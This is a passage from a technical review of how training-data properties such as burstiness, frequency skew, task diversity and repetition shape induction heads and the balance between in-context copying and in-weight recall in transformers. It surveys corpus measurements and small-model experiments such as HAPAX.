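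Burstiness therefore changes how fast an induction head forms, but not the operations that make it up. Musat and colleagues proved that on tasks of this kind, a network whose weights start as a combination of certain elementary operations remains one throughout training. For two layers with one head each, there are 28 of these operations, and training mainly used four: the three steps of an induction head (attending to the previous token, matching and copying) and recall of the current token's usual partner. When the researchers restricted training to these four, the network learned in much the same way. The proof requires that tokens be interchangeable and that pairs shift position at random. Neither condition depends on how often a pair recurs, so the result holds at every level of burstiness.

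The proof covers average gradients and a network that already starts in the right form. The evidence that ordinary networks move towards this form is experimental. Real words are also far from interchangeable. Even in this simplified setting, the data did not determine where the circuit would form. A three-layer network could build its induction head from any of three pairs of layers, depending on its random starting weights.

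### Frequency skew

Chan and colleagues' burstiness experiments used equally common characters, and no network kept both abilities. They then drew the characters from a Zipfian distribution, in which the character of rank $r$ among $K$ characters has probability

$$p(r) = \frac{r^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k^{-\alpha}}.$$

The researchers rotated and flipped the drawings to get 12,800 characters, and they made 90% of the sequences bursty. At $\alpha = 0$ all characters are equally common, and a larger $\alpha$ means more skew. At $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common characters account for about 29% of draws, and the one at rank 10,000 comes up about once in 100,000. At $\alpha = 2$, the top ten account for 94%.

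Without skew, the network learned only from context. With strong skew, it memorized the ten most common characters and lost the ability to use the context. At $\alpha = 1$ it did well on both tests, because the common characters recurred often enough to memorize and the many rare ones still made it useful to copy from the context. It did not memorize the rare characters at any level of skew. Word frequencies in many languages also have an exponent near 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and note that the best value may differ under other training conditions.

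This result counts against the view that a network must be in one regime or the other. The network trained at $\alpha = 1$ cannot have relied only on copying, which would fail the memory test, or only on recall, which would fail on new characters. The same weights, trained on one data distribution, handled common and new items differently. However, the tests never included a context label that conflicted with a memorized one, so they cannot show whether the network switches between the two mechanisms or blends them.

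Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the task in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* and found that in-context learning and memory survived together only under narrow conditions, with neither reaching its best level. Twelve layers gave better in-context learning and worse memory than four. Widening the image encoder from 64 to 512 dimensions almost eliminated in-context learning, even though the transformer still received 64 numbers per image. When Chen and colleagues gave the context and the query separate pathways, a single network did well on both tests across their settings. Part of the conflict may therefore come from the way a standard transformer encodes the context and the query in the same vectors, rather than from the data.

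### Rare tasks

Skew can also apply to whole tasks. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, describe each task by a vector of parameters $\theta$ and the pretraining data by a probability density $\pi(\theta)$ over tasks. A heavy-tailed density falls off slowly, so unusual tasks still turn up in training. For an ideal predictor that has seen $T$ examples of a task $\theta^*$, they bound the error in identifying the task by

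$$\frac{C}{T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The less probable the task was in pretraining, the more examples the predictor needs.

For a task far from the center, the logarithm grows like $\theta^2$ under a normal distribution but only like $4 \log|\theta|$ under a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Ignoring constants, these values are 100 and about 9 at ten units from the center. The bound would then require about eleven times as many examples for a model pretrained on the normal distribution as for one pretrained on the t-distribution.

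When there are few pretraining tasks, heavy tails make a low training error a less reliable sign that the network will do well on new tasks, because a small sample contains few of the extreme ones. Azizian and Hasan tested this in transformers trained on linear regression. With unlimited tasks, pretraining on normally distributed tasks worked best on test tasks near the center, and heavy-tailed pretraining worked best on distant ones. With few tasks, the advantage on distant ones disappeared. Long-range dependence within a sequence, which is also typical of text, made a shortage of tasks more harmful. In one experiment with long-range dependence, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error, but with weaker dependence the error hardly changed.

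Azizian and Hasan regard Chan and colleagues' results as consistent with this trade-off, but the results match it only loosely. A larger Zipf exponent means a thinner tail, and in-context learning was strongest at $\alpha = 0$, where the tail is heaviest. The network trained at that setting lacked memory for common items, which is a different weakness from poor generalization. The theory also assumes an ideal predictor, and the experiments used only numerical tasks.

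### Repetition

Zucchet and colleagues worked out how much in-context repetition and repeated data each speed up the learning of attention. In their simplest task, the network receives $T$ random vectors of dimension $d$ and must learn to attend to the relevant one and apply a fixed linear function to it. The loss barely falls at first, and this plateau lasts for a time proportional to $T\sqrt{d}/B$ if the relevant vector occurs $B$ times in each context. Repetition shortens the plateau because attention is uniform before training, so the relevant vector gets $B$ times the weight it would get from one occurrence.

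Repetition across the training data works through the weights. If one particular vector is the relevant one in a share $p$ of all sequences, the network learns the correct output for that vector early. Attending to the relevant position then pays off sooner, which speeds up learning for all other vectors. The plateau is proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}.$$

With $d = 64$, making one vector relevant in half of all sequences shortens the plateau to about a quarter of its length, the same effect as four occurrences in every context. Zucchet and colleagues found that repeated data helped only temporarily and slowed learning in the long run. A document that recurs throughout a corpus could therefore help a model develop attention early on, and later favour recall of that document.

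### The hybrid that replaces copying

Long training on bursty data does not always end in pure recall. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a shorter version of the image task. Each input contained two labelled examples and a query, and one of the examples always showed the same character as the query. The networks learned to copy and later lost the ability, as some of the Markov networks did. But they then scored barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the context. They had learned a hybrid strategy of using their weights to determine which label belongs to the query, then finding that label in the context and copying it.

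A test with swapped labels distinguishes the strategies. Suppose that character X was labeled 24 and character Y was labeled 25 in training, and the context swaps these labels. Given another drawing of X, a network that copies the label from context outputs 25, while one that uses the hybrid strategy outputs 24. The networks shifted from outputting 25 to outputting 24 over training, and both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

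The strategies compete for the first layer. Its heads attend to the previous token during copying, which links each label to the image before it, and to their own position under the hybrid. The second layer hardly changes. When Singh and colleagues put its final weights into earlier versions of the network, only versions from the very start of training behaved differently. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the balance between the strategies stopped changing. Both strategies therefore use the same second-layer induction heads, so finding these heads does not show which strategy the network is using.

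Because the hybrid and copying share the second layer, learning the hybrid can also help a network learn to copy. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences with reshuffled labels, where only copying works, and it learned very slowly. When they gave it the second layer and output weights from the end of an ordinary run, it learned quickly. Those weights might have kept traces of the earlier copying phase, so the researchers repeated the test with weights from a network whose data allowed only the hybrid. Weights taken between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Learning the hybrid therefore builds a part that copying needs, but that part eventually becomes too specialized to help. A network that had fully learned the hybrid never learned to copy when its training continued on ordinary bursty data.

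They summarized these dynamics in a small model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (\ell_{\text{copy}} + \mu)\,\ell_{\text{hybrid}} + \kappa\,\|a \otimes d\|^2.$$

Here $a$ and $d$ stand for the first-layer parts of copying and the hybrid, and the last term penalizes having both. The shared second-layer parts appear in both $\ell_{\text{copy}}$ and $\ell_{\text{hybrid}}$. A positive $\mu$ means copying can never reduce the loss as far as the hybrid can. If $\mu$ is zero, copying remains dominant permanently because it forms faster.

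In the original task, the network had to match two different drawings of the same character. To make copying more accurate, Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing in the context and the query. Copying then persisted, including in a 12-layer network. Repeated words in text are often exact matches, so text may be closer to this version of the task than to the original.

### What to expect of web text

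Fine-tuned language models show a similar trade-off. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026, *Contrast Matters*) trained four models with one to eight billion parameters on translation and other tasks, placing solved examples in each training prompt. When these examples were chosen at random, the models gradually stopped benefiting from relevant ones. When the examples were similar to the target, the models continued to use the context but usually learned less of the task in their weights. Training with a mixture of both preserved both abilities. Because the models were fine-tuned on one task at a time, the results support the direction of the effect but do not show what pretraining produces.

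The experiments predict that, in web text, whether a model recalls or copies depends more on the individual item than on the domain. Recall should dominate when a phrase is common across the corpus, has a stable continuation and seldom recurs within a page. The model should rely mostly on copying for a name that is rare in the corpus but frequent in one document, such as that of a minor character in a novel or a variable in a program. For common items that also recur locally, both mechanisms lower the loss, so a blend or a hybrid is likely. The synthetic tasks do not show how common an item in text must be for recall to dominate.

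Code and news would then differ mainly because they contain these kinds of items in different proportions. If researchers matched items from both for frequency, burstiness and predictability from context, most of the difference in how much a model copies should disappear. A large remaining difference would suggest that the model uses different mechanisms for code and news.

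## How web corpora score on diversity, burstiness and repetition

To test on web text whether copying depends on an item's frequency and burstiness, researchers need to measure both properties in that text, along with repetition and task diversity. Repetition is the easiest of the four to measure because a program can count identical strings. Web text doesn't list the tasks it contains, so task diversity is the hardest.

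### Counting tasks without a list

The simplest substitute is a list of sources. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, trained models on SlimPajama, a public corpus with seven sources: two collections of web pages (CommonCrawl and C4), Wikipedia, books, GitHub code, the question-and-answer site StackExchange and scientific papers. If each source counts as one task, C4 is a single task. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, found that C4's largest website supplies less than 0.05% of its text, so C4 must contain more than 2,000 sites. Gibson and colleagues' lower threshold of 94 Markov chains lies between the counts by source and by website, though that threshold would not apply to text anyway. The ranking of websites also depends on the unit, since C4's largest site is the *New York Times*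 by pages and Google Patents by tokens.

Another approach treats each document as a draw from a hidden process, such as the conventions for writing a short biography. GINC, an artificial corpus, works this way. Each latent concept corresponds to a hidden Markov model, a random process whose unseen state determines which tokens are likely, and this model generates the document. Researchers set the number of concepts in GINC, but for real text they would have to infer it, and the answer would depend on how much two documents can differ and still count as products of the same process. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* raises a related doubt about Markov mixtures as a model of pretraining, namely that successive batches of text are unlikely to come from completely different distributions. A news story and a forum post in English share most of their grammar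 and common words, while two random transition matrices have no such shared structure.

### The diversity coefficient

Miranda, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Scale*, avoid counting tasks and measure how much samples of a corpus differ from one another. They take a batch of text $B$ and fine-tune the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on it. For each weight $w_i$, they then calculate how sensitive the model's predictions on the batch are to that weight:

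$$f_{B,i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i} \log p_w(\hat x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)^2\right],$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the token that the model predicts at position $t$. The vector $f_B$ records which weights matter for this batch. The diversity coefficient of a corpus $D$ is the average cosine distance between the vectors of two random batches:

$$\text{div}(D) = \mathbb{E}_{B_1,B_2 \sim D}\left[1 - \frac{f_{B_1}\cdot f_{B_2}}{\|f_{B_1}\|\,\|f_{B_2}\|}\right].$$

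A corpus that consists almost entirely of one repeated token scores 0.05, and a corpus of uniformly random tokens scores 0.40. Real corpora fall in between, with patents at 0.158, posts from the technology forum Hacker News at 0.201, and C4 at 0.237.

The order is plausible, but the coefficient does not measure task diversity in the sense of the Markov experiments. Uniformly random tokens get the highest score, even though they come from a single process, like rolls of one fair die with some 50,000 sides, and so represent only one task. On GINC, the coefficient rose with the number of latent concepts but levelled off, which Miranda and colleagues attribute to the small size of the artificial data. It also rose with vocabulary size when the number of concepts stayed the same, so a difference between two real corpora may come from their vocabularies rather than their tasks.

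The coefficient also depends on how researchers form the batches. For a mixture of five parts of The Pile, a large public corpus, it was 0.217 when each batch contained text from all five parts and 0.294 when each batch came from a single part. Mixing sources within batches makes the batches more alike, so a corpus with a thousand kinds of text could score low if every batch contained a little of each. The Pile as a whole (0.246) scores slightly below its own web-crawl component (0.250).

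The coefficient may still be useful for choosing training data. Miranda and colleagues trained models of various sizes on patents, on medical abstracts and on both together. Loss on general web text fell as the coefficient rose, and the combination had the highest coefficient. But the combination also covered more subjects and vocabulary than either part, which alone could explain the lower loss. We also can't tell from a lower loss which algorithm a model learned.

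### Duplicated documents

Repeated data is easier to define. Elazar and colleagues searched each of ten corpora for documents with identical text. More than 60% of the documents in The Pile had at least one exact copy, as did about half of those in RedPajama, another public training corpus. C4 had none, because its developers had removed them.

The share of documents that have a duplicate overstates how much of a corpus is redundant, because one copy of each text is worth keeping. In The Pile, 139 million of 211 million documents (66%) belong to 64.6 million groups of identical texts, or about 2.2 copies per group. Keeping one copy from each group would remove 35% of the corpus. In LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions, only 54% of documents have a duplicate, but the groups are larger, so keeping one copy from each would remove 39%.

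The number of copies per text matters more for recall than either percentage. The Pile's developers deliberately repeated some sources, yet its most frequent duplicate occurs only about 3,800 times. In OSCAR, a web corpus, a notice telling visitors to register before logging in occurs 1.8 million times. That notice adds about as many redundant documents as 1.8 million different texts with two copies each, but a model is far more likely to memorize the notice.

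Exact matching also misses pages that differ in one detail. C4 contains clusters of pages from a reverse phone lookup site that share a template but list different numbers. A model could recall the template, but if the number recurs on a page, the model can reliably predict it only by copying it from earlier on that page. Nearly 1% of The Pile's documents are exactly 8,194 characters long because they come from a set of mathematics problems truncated to that length.

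Elazar and colleagues also counted sequences of ten tokens. The most common in C4 is a row of ten question marks, which occurs 9 million times. Website boilerplate is common too, as are runs of bracketed reference numbers in two collections of scientific papers. These counts cover a whole corpus, so they do not show how often a sequence recurs within one context.

### Repetition within a context window

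*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* defines two measures of repetition that are relevant to whether induction heads form. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the same window. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before.

In the sequence "Ada Byron met Babbage before Ada Byron wrote", two of the eight words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.25. The second "Ada" is followed by "Byron" again, but the second "Byron" is followed by "wrote" instead of "met", so the reliability is 0.5. If a tokenizer splits "Byron" into "By" and "ron", there are ten tokens and three repeats, two of which are followed by the same token as before. The frequency rises to 0.30 and the reliability to 0.67. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* notes that subword tokenization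 inflates the number of repeated pairs. Tokenizers split rare names and identifiers more often than common words, so the inflation probably varies between kinds of text.

The frequency also depends on window length. If the same eight words fall into two windows of four, it drops to zero. In natural text, longer windows contain more repeated pairs.

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, counted repeated sequences in windows of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, C4 and OpenWebText, another web corpus. They found many repeats, including sequences of 20 tokens, and substantial differences between the corpora, which they attribute to the variety of formats. They counted exact repeats because, in their version of the image-label task, a single exact copy of the query image in the context was enough for in-context learning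 to emerge, even without high burstiness.

One example is a Wikipedia list of mythological figures, where the same wedding and the same enemies appear in entry after entry. An ordinary biography on the same site would contain far fewer repeats. A corpus average doesn't show whether repetition is spread thinly across all pages or concentrated on a few. If one window in a hundred contained 200 repeated sequences and the others contained none, the average would be two per window, even though no window contained two.

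What a longer window adds also depends on the kind of text. Elazar and colleagues' totals imply an average of about 420 tokens per document in C4, 2,800 in The Stack (a corpus of source code) and 5,300 in S2ORC (scientific papers). These averages depend on the tokenizer, and a few very long documents raise them, but the differences are large. A window of 2,048 tokens holds four or five web pages of average length but less than half of an average paper. A longer window would therefore take in more of the same paper, with its recurring terms, but in web text it would mostly take in other pages.

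Developers choose which documents share a training window. Most training pipelines fill a window with randomly chosen documents and let the model attend to all of them. Zhao and colleagues compared this with filling each window from one source, grouping documents that share many words, and restricting attention to the current document. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds text easier to predict. With 2,048-token windows, restricting attention reduced perplexity on GitHub code by 23%, from 5.5 to 4.3, but on books by only 4%. Using random documents from the same source hardly helped with code, while grouping similar documents reduced perplexity to 4.6. Zhao and colleagues suggest that unrelated context is more disruptive when a model learns code. In-context repetition thus depends partly on the training set-up, so two models trained on the same corpus can encounter different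 amounts.

### Burstiness

Word frequency alone says nothing about burstiness. The linguist Adam Kilgarriff called this the "whelk" problem, because a text about whelks will use the word in nearly every sentence, however rare it is elsewhere. A simple measure divides a word's total occurrences by the number of documents that contain it:

$$b(w) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } w}{\text{documents containing } w}.$$

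A word that occurs 1,000 times across 1,000 documents scores 1, and one that occurs 1,000 times across 20 documents scores 50. The ratio can also be high for words like "the", which can be ruled out by checking the share of documents that contain each word.

*Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) gives examples of topical words in OpenWebText, such as "game", "Trump" and "government", that are nearly as frequent as function words. If these topical words also cluster within documents, a model is likely to use a blend or a hybrid strategy for them, but word frequencies alone don't measure how strongly they cluster.

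Researchers could calculate $b(w)$ for many web corpora with existing tools. Elazar and colleagues' search index counts how often a string occurs and returns the documents that contain it, although their sixteen published analyses do not include burstiness. Other work on burstiness uses different material, such as the public-domain books from Project Gutenberg analysed in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (Degli Esposti and Montemurro, 2026). Books are much longer than most web pages and have no menus or login notices, so burstiness values from books may not hold for the web.

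### Kinds of text compared

The table below combines diversity coefficients from Miranda and colleagues with findings on repetition from Bratulić and colleagues and Elazar and colleagues. An empty cell means that these sources give no measurement for that kind of text.

| Kind of text | Diversity coefficient | Burstiness | In-context repetition | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.237 (C4), 0.250 (web crawl in The Pile) | | Repeats of up to 20 tokens (C4) | No exact copies in C4, but clusters of template pages |
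| Encyclopedic prose | 0.214 (WikiText-103, from Wikipedia) | | Repeats of up to 20 tokens, some from lists | |
| Forums | 0.201 (Hacker News) | | | Near-identical help pages for forum software (OSCAR) |
| Medical abstracts | 0.168 (PubMed) | | | |
| Patents | 0.158 | | | |
| Website boilerplate | | | | One notice with 1.8 million copies (OSCAR) |
| Source code | | | | Short template-generated files (The Pile) |
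| News, tables, dialogue | | | | |

Source code, news, tables and dialogue matter most for the by-domain view but have the fewest measurements. The diversity coefficients are comparable with one another, but the repetition entries cover different corpora in different units, so they cannot be used to rank the kinds of text.

### Whether one value can describe a corpus

A single value for a whole corpus is a poor guide to which algorithm a model will learn, though it can answer narrower questions, such as how many documents a developer would remove by deleting exact copies. Suppose that half of a corpus consists of configuration files in which 60% of tokens are repeats, and the other half consists of short news items in which 10% are. The corpus average is 35%, a level that occurs in neither half. A network trained on data with 35% repeats throughout might learn a different algorithm from one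 trained on this mixture.

Separate averages for code and news would be better, but they would still not show how frequency and burstiness combine in individual items. Two corpora can have the same average frequency and the same average burstiness but very different numbers of rare, bursty names. A useful description would therefore give the joint distribution of frequency and burstiness for each kind of text, with the same tokenizer, window length and packing method throughout.

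*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus. The metadata for each of the 26.5 million Slovak documents include its web address and the size of its group of near-duplicates, and queries across all of them take less than a second. A query could therefore measure repeated data by website for that corpus, but measuring burstiness and in-context repetition would require reading the text itself.

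## Which small-model findings hold when training on natural text

Corpus counts measure how much repetition is in the training data, but not how much is required for a model to learn to copy. To investigate this, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained small language models from scratch on data with different amounts of repetition, then looked for induction heads (*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*). Most of the models had two layers and 50 million parameters.

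Their two measures of repetition, frequency and reliability, can be written as formulas. Let $c(w)$ be the number of times that token $w$ occurs in a window of $n$ tokens, and $c(wv)$ the number of times that $v$ directly follows $w$. Then

$$P(A,B,\dots,A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0), \qquad P(B \mid A,B,\dots,A) = \frac{\sum_{w,v}\max(c(wv)-1,\,0)}{\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0)}.$$

Multiplying frequency by reliability gives the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair, which are the tokens an induction head can predict. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3 gives 3%, and so does a frequency of 0.3 with a reliability of 0.1, but in the second case copying is wrong nine times out of ten.

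They detected induction heads with the usual test, which gives the model a random sequence twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1.

### When induction heads form in web text

In the first experiment, Aoyama and colleagues trained the models on a billion tokens of English from CC-100, a corpus of filtered Common Crawl pages. They varied the window length from 4 to 2,048 tokens and the batch size (the number of windows per weight update) from 4 to 512. They defined the onset as the point where the best head's score starts to rise.

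With windows of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. For longer windows, a simple law predicts the number of training tokens $N$ before the onset from the batch size $B$ and the window length $C$:

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000.$$

The law gives about 46 million tokens with 16 windows of 1,024 tokens per update, and about 820 million with Pythia's 1,024 windows of 2,048 tokens.

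The law fits 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and its predictions correlate with the observed values at $r = .986$. That correlation overstates the law's accuracy, because $N$ is defined as the number of updates times $B$ times $C$, so batch size and window length enter both the predicted and the observed values. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues used the law to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit, and it explained 77% to 93% of the variance. All the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models, which all use the same batch size and window length.

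Model size had no detectable effect on the onset, whereas in Park and colleagues' Markov experiments, wider networks needed far more chains for pair generalizing. The two results are compatible if size mainly affects memorizing, which competes with the induction head in Gibson and colleagues' account. Aoyama and colleagues did not measure memorizing, so their results cannot confirm this explanation.

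They also tested repetition separately from window length. They kept the windows at 64 tokens and selected natural passages so that a chosen share contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the best head's score climb faster and end higher, but it had no statistically significant effect on the onset. When only 30% of windows contained a repeated pair, no induction head formed.

In the synthetic tasks of Zucchet and colleagues, repetition clearly made learning take off sooner. The web-text result is limited evidence that natural text differs from the synthetic tasks, because the trend was also towards an earlier onset and the experiment compared only a few mixtures. Selecting passages could also have changed more than repetition, since passages with many repeated pairs are more likely to be lists or boilerplate.

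### The boundary in frequency and reliability

For the second experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text. They counted how often each token follows another in CC-100, using a vocabulary of 10,000, and sampled sequences of 64 tokens from these statistics. The first half of each sequence contained no repeats. In the second half, they set the frequency and reliability. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities.

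Induction heads formed when both values were high enough. A logistic curve describes the best head's score $S$ at the end of training as a function of frequency $f$ and reliability $r$:

$$S = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl[-4.30\,(0.472\ln f + 1.251\ln r + 2.322)\bigr]}.$$

The bracketed sum is zero, and the predicted score one half, when

$$r = 0.156\, f^{-0.378}.$$

The boundary is at a reliability of $0.156 \times 0.1^{-0.378} \approx 0.37$ when the frequency is 0.1, and about 0.89 when it is 0.01. A tenfold drop in frequency therefore multiplies the required reliability by about 2.4.

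The boundary marks a predicted score of one half, and weaker heads can form below it. In the grid, they formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, where the curve predicts a score of 0.24. At a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, the number of repeated pairs is the same, but the predicted score is 0.01 and no head formed. Reliability probably matters more than frequency because every repeat with a new continuation trains the network not to copy.

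Natural text does not fit this boundary well. The table compares four corpora in windows of 64 tokens, the length used to fit the curve. The frequencies and reliabilities are averages that Aoyama and colleagues measured with GPT-2's tokenizer. The last column shows the result of their formula for each frequency.

| Corpus | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
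| CC-100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Only The Pile lies above the boundary. The curve predicts a score of nearly zero for CC-100, yet models trained on it with 64-token windows formed induction heads after about 20,000 updates. Based on the failure or near-failure at 32 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues guess that the thresholds for natural text are between 0.1 and 0.2 for frequency and between 0.1 and 0.15 for reliability. Even that reliability range is above the average listed for CC-100 in the table.

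One likely reason is that natural repetition is uneven. The artificial sequences had the same repetition rates for every token, whereas a name in a news story repeats much more reliably than "of". Reliability in CC-100 varied widely between windows, with a standard deviation (0.09) larger than its average (0.07). Natural text also contains longer repeated phrases and a consistent topic, which token-pair statistics leave out. The experiment therefore supports the claim that copying needs enough reliable repetition, but we cannot use its formula to determine whether a given corpus has enough.

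### Which other properties of the data matter

In the third experiment, the researchers built the Markov chains from scratch. They varied whether the next token depends on the current one, whether tokens fall into categories with similar continuations, and whether token frequencies are uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian. They trained models at several levels of repetition for each of the nine possible combinations.

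When frequency and reliability were both 0.1, no combination of properties produced induction heads. When both were 0.9, the heads formed in every chain where the next token depends on the current one. The other properties mattered only near the boundary between these outcomes. With frequency at 0.1 and reliability at 0.3, heads formed only in the chain with dependence, categories and Zipfian frequencies. Natural language has all three properties, which may explain why the chains sampled from CC-100 statistics also produced heads at that setting.

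The role of dependence between tokens is less certain. Measures of what heads contribute to the output, rather than where they attend, did show copying in highly repetitive chains of nominally independent tokens. The sampling procedure may explain this, because imposing repeated pairs on independent tokens makes them depend on one another.

Chan and colleagues found that Zipfian skew let a network keep both copying and recall. The Markov-chain result concerns only whether copying develops, and its data are still artificial. Neither experiment shows what would happen if developers removed the skew from natural text.

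### Why longer contexts have opposite effects

The effect of context length is the clearest case of a result that reverses. Zucchet and colleagues trained transformers on a recall task in which the network sees a list of key-value pairs, then one of the keys, and must output the matching value. The time the network took to learn the task grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the list made learning take nearly five times as long. Similarly, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time until an induction head forms in a simplified two-layer transformer grows with the square of the context length.

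In web text, the onset comes earlier when windows are longer. The law for $N$ implies that the number of updates before the onset is proportional to $B^{-0.37}C^{-0.62}$, so doubling the window length $C$ reduces the number of updates by about 35%.

Aoyama and colleagues explain the difference by separating three effects of a longer window: it makes the relevant token harder to find by adding distractors and distance, it gives the model more tokens per update, and it contains more repeated pairs. The recall task isolates the first effect, because each sequence has one query and a longer list only adds wrong answers. In web text, the model learns from predictions at nearly every position. As CC-100 windows grow from 64 to 2,048 tokens, frequency rises from 0.17 to 0.53 and reliability from 0.07 to 0.17.

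This is consistent with Zucchet and colleagues' formula for the initial plateau in their regression task, which implies that a longer sequence causes no delay if the relevant token's occurrences grow as fast as the sequence. The synthetic tasks isolated the effect of length by keeping the amount of relevant repetition fixed, but it does not stay fixed when developers train on longer windows of web text.

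The reversal appears only when the onset is measured in updates. When it is measured in training tokens, longer windows delay the onset in web text too, because $N$ grows with $C^{0.38}$. In a series with windows of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues also saw signs that the longest windows might delay the onset even in updates. They suggest that the benefits of extra tokens and repetition level off while retrieval keeps getting harder, but they have not established this.

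A model that forms induction heads earlier is not necessarily better. With 1,024-token windows, final loss improved as the batch size grew to 64 and worsened beyond that, although induction heads kept appearing earlier or at about the same time. All these models trained on a billion tokens, so those with larger batches had fewer updates to learn everything else.

### Training without a reward for copying

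In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on unaltered text from The Pile with Pythia's settings, but excluded from the loss every token that completes a repeated pair. If "public static void" occurs twice in a window, the second "static" and the second "void" stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The researchers call this method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

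The rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. Aoyama and colleagues' measurements support a figure of this size, since multiplying their average frequency and reliability for The Pile, in windows of 2,048 tokens, gives 33% to 40%, depending on the tokenizer.

By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. With a stricter version, which also excluded pairs of similar tokens such as "National" with and without a leading space, it was 89% lower. To test whether losing training signal alone caused the drop, the researchers trained another model with the same number of excluded tokens chosen at random. After 5,000 updates, that model's copying accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

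The result confirms, at a realistic scale, that copying depends on repeated pairs in the training signal. Şahin and colleagues also describe work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who made induction heads form earlier, later or not at all in a three-million-parameter language model by giving selected tokens more or less weight in training.

The HAPAX model could still do other kinds of in-context learning. The researchers tested it and the ordinary model on 34 tasks that require an answer not simply taken from the input. One prompt, for example, pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then asks for the capital of Egypt. With five examples per prompt, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%. In some tasks the right answer can also occur as the label of an earlier example, which rewards copying. When the researchers ruled this out, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and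 the HAPAX model scored 22.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training.

The HAPAX model's advantage on the stricter test should be interpreted cautiously. HAPAX excludes repeats that continue as before from the loss but keeps those that continue differently, so training penalizes copying. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six made the correct token less likely when it was a repeat, compared with two in the ordinary model. A model that avoids repeating its context would have an advantage when the answer is never among the examples, but would do badly when the answers are a few recurring labels. On three sentence-classification tasks, the HAPAX model scored 9.4% on the standard test, while the ordinary model scored 39.2%.

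None of this accounts for the survival of in-context learning, since avoiding Athens and Beijing is not enough to produce Cairo. But accuracy was low in absolute terms, only 4% to 6% on word translation, and the main comparison used one training run per method. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters and two further runs of the smaller model showed similar trends.

The experiment also affects how to interpret earlier evidence about induction heads. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning from the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. In the ordinary model, this measure improved suddenly when induction heads formed. When Şahin and colleagues restricted it to tokens that copying cannot predict, the sudden improvement disappeared and the ordinary and HAPAX models performed about equally. The sudden improvement therefore reflects copying and does not show that other kinds of in-context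 learning begin at the same time.

### Heads and text patterns behind other in-context learning

This remaining ability may come from function-vector heads, which carry information about which task the examples represent. Şahin and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that these heads have a larger causal effect on few-shot performance than induction heads do. Yin and Steinhardt also found correlational evidence that some function-vector heads start out as induction heads. The HAPAX results make it less likely that they need to start that way. Only one head in the HAPAX model ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model, but function-vector heads still developed and mattered for the tasks. A weak or brief induction stage remains possible, because HAPAX reduced prefix matching without eliminating it.

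Disabling attention heads in trained models supports a similar division of labour. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test on artificial token sequences. Removing the output of all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a three-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

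On meaningful text, a model can copy meaning as well as exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, disabling the token induction heads led models to paraphrase passages they would otherwise have copied word for word. The remaining concept induction heads also handled word-level translation. Synthetic tasks with arbitrary symbols cannot reveal this second route, because a random token has no meaning to paraphrase.

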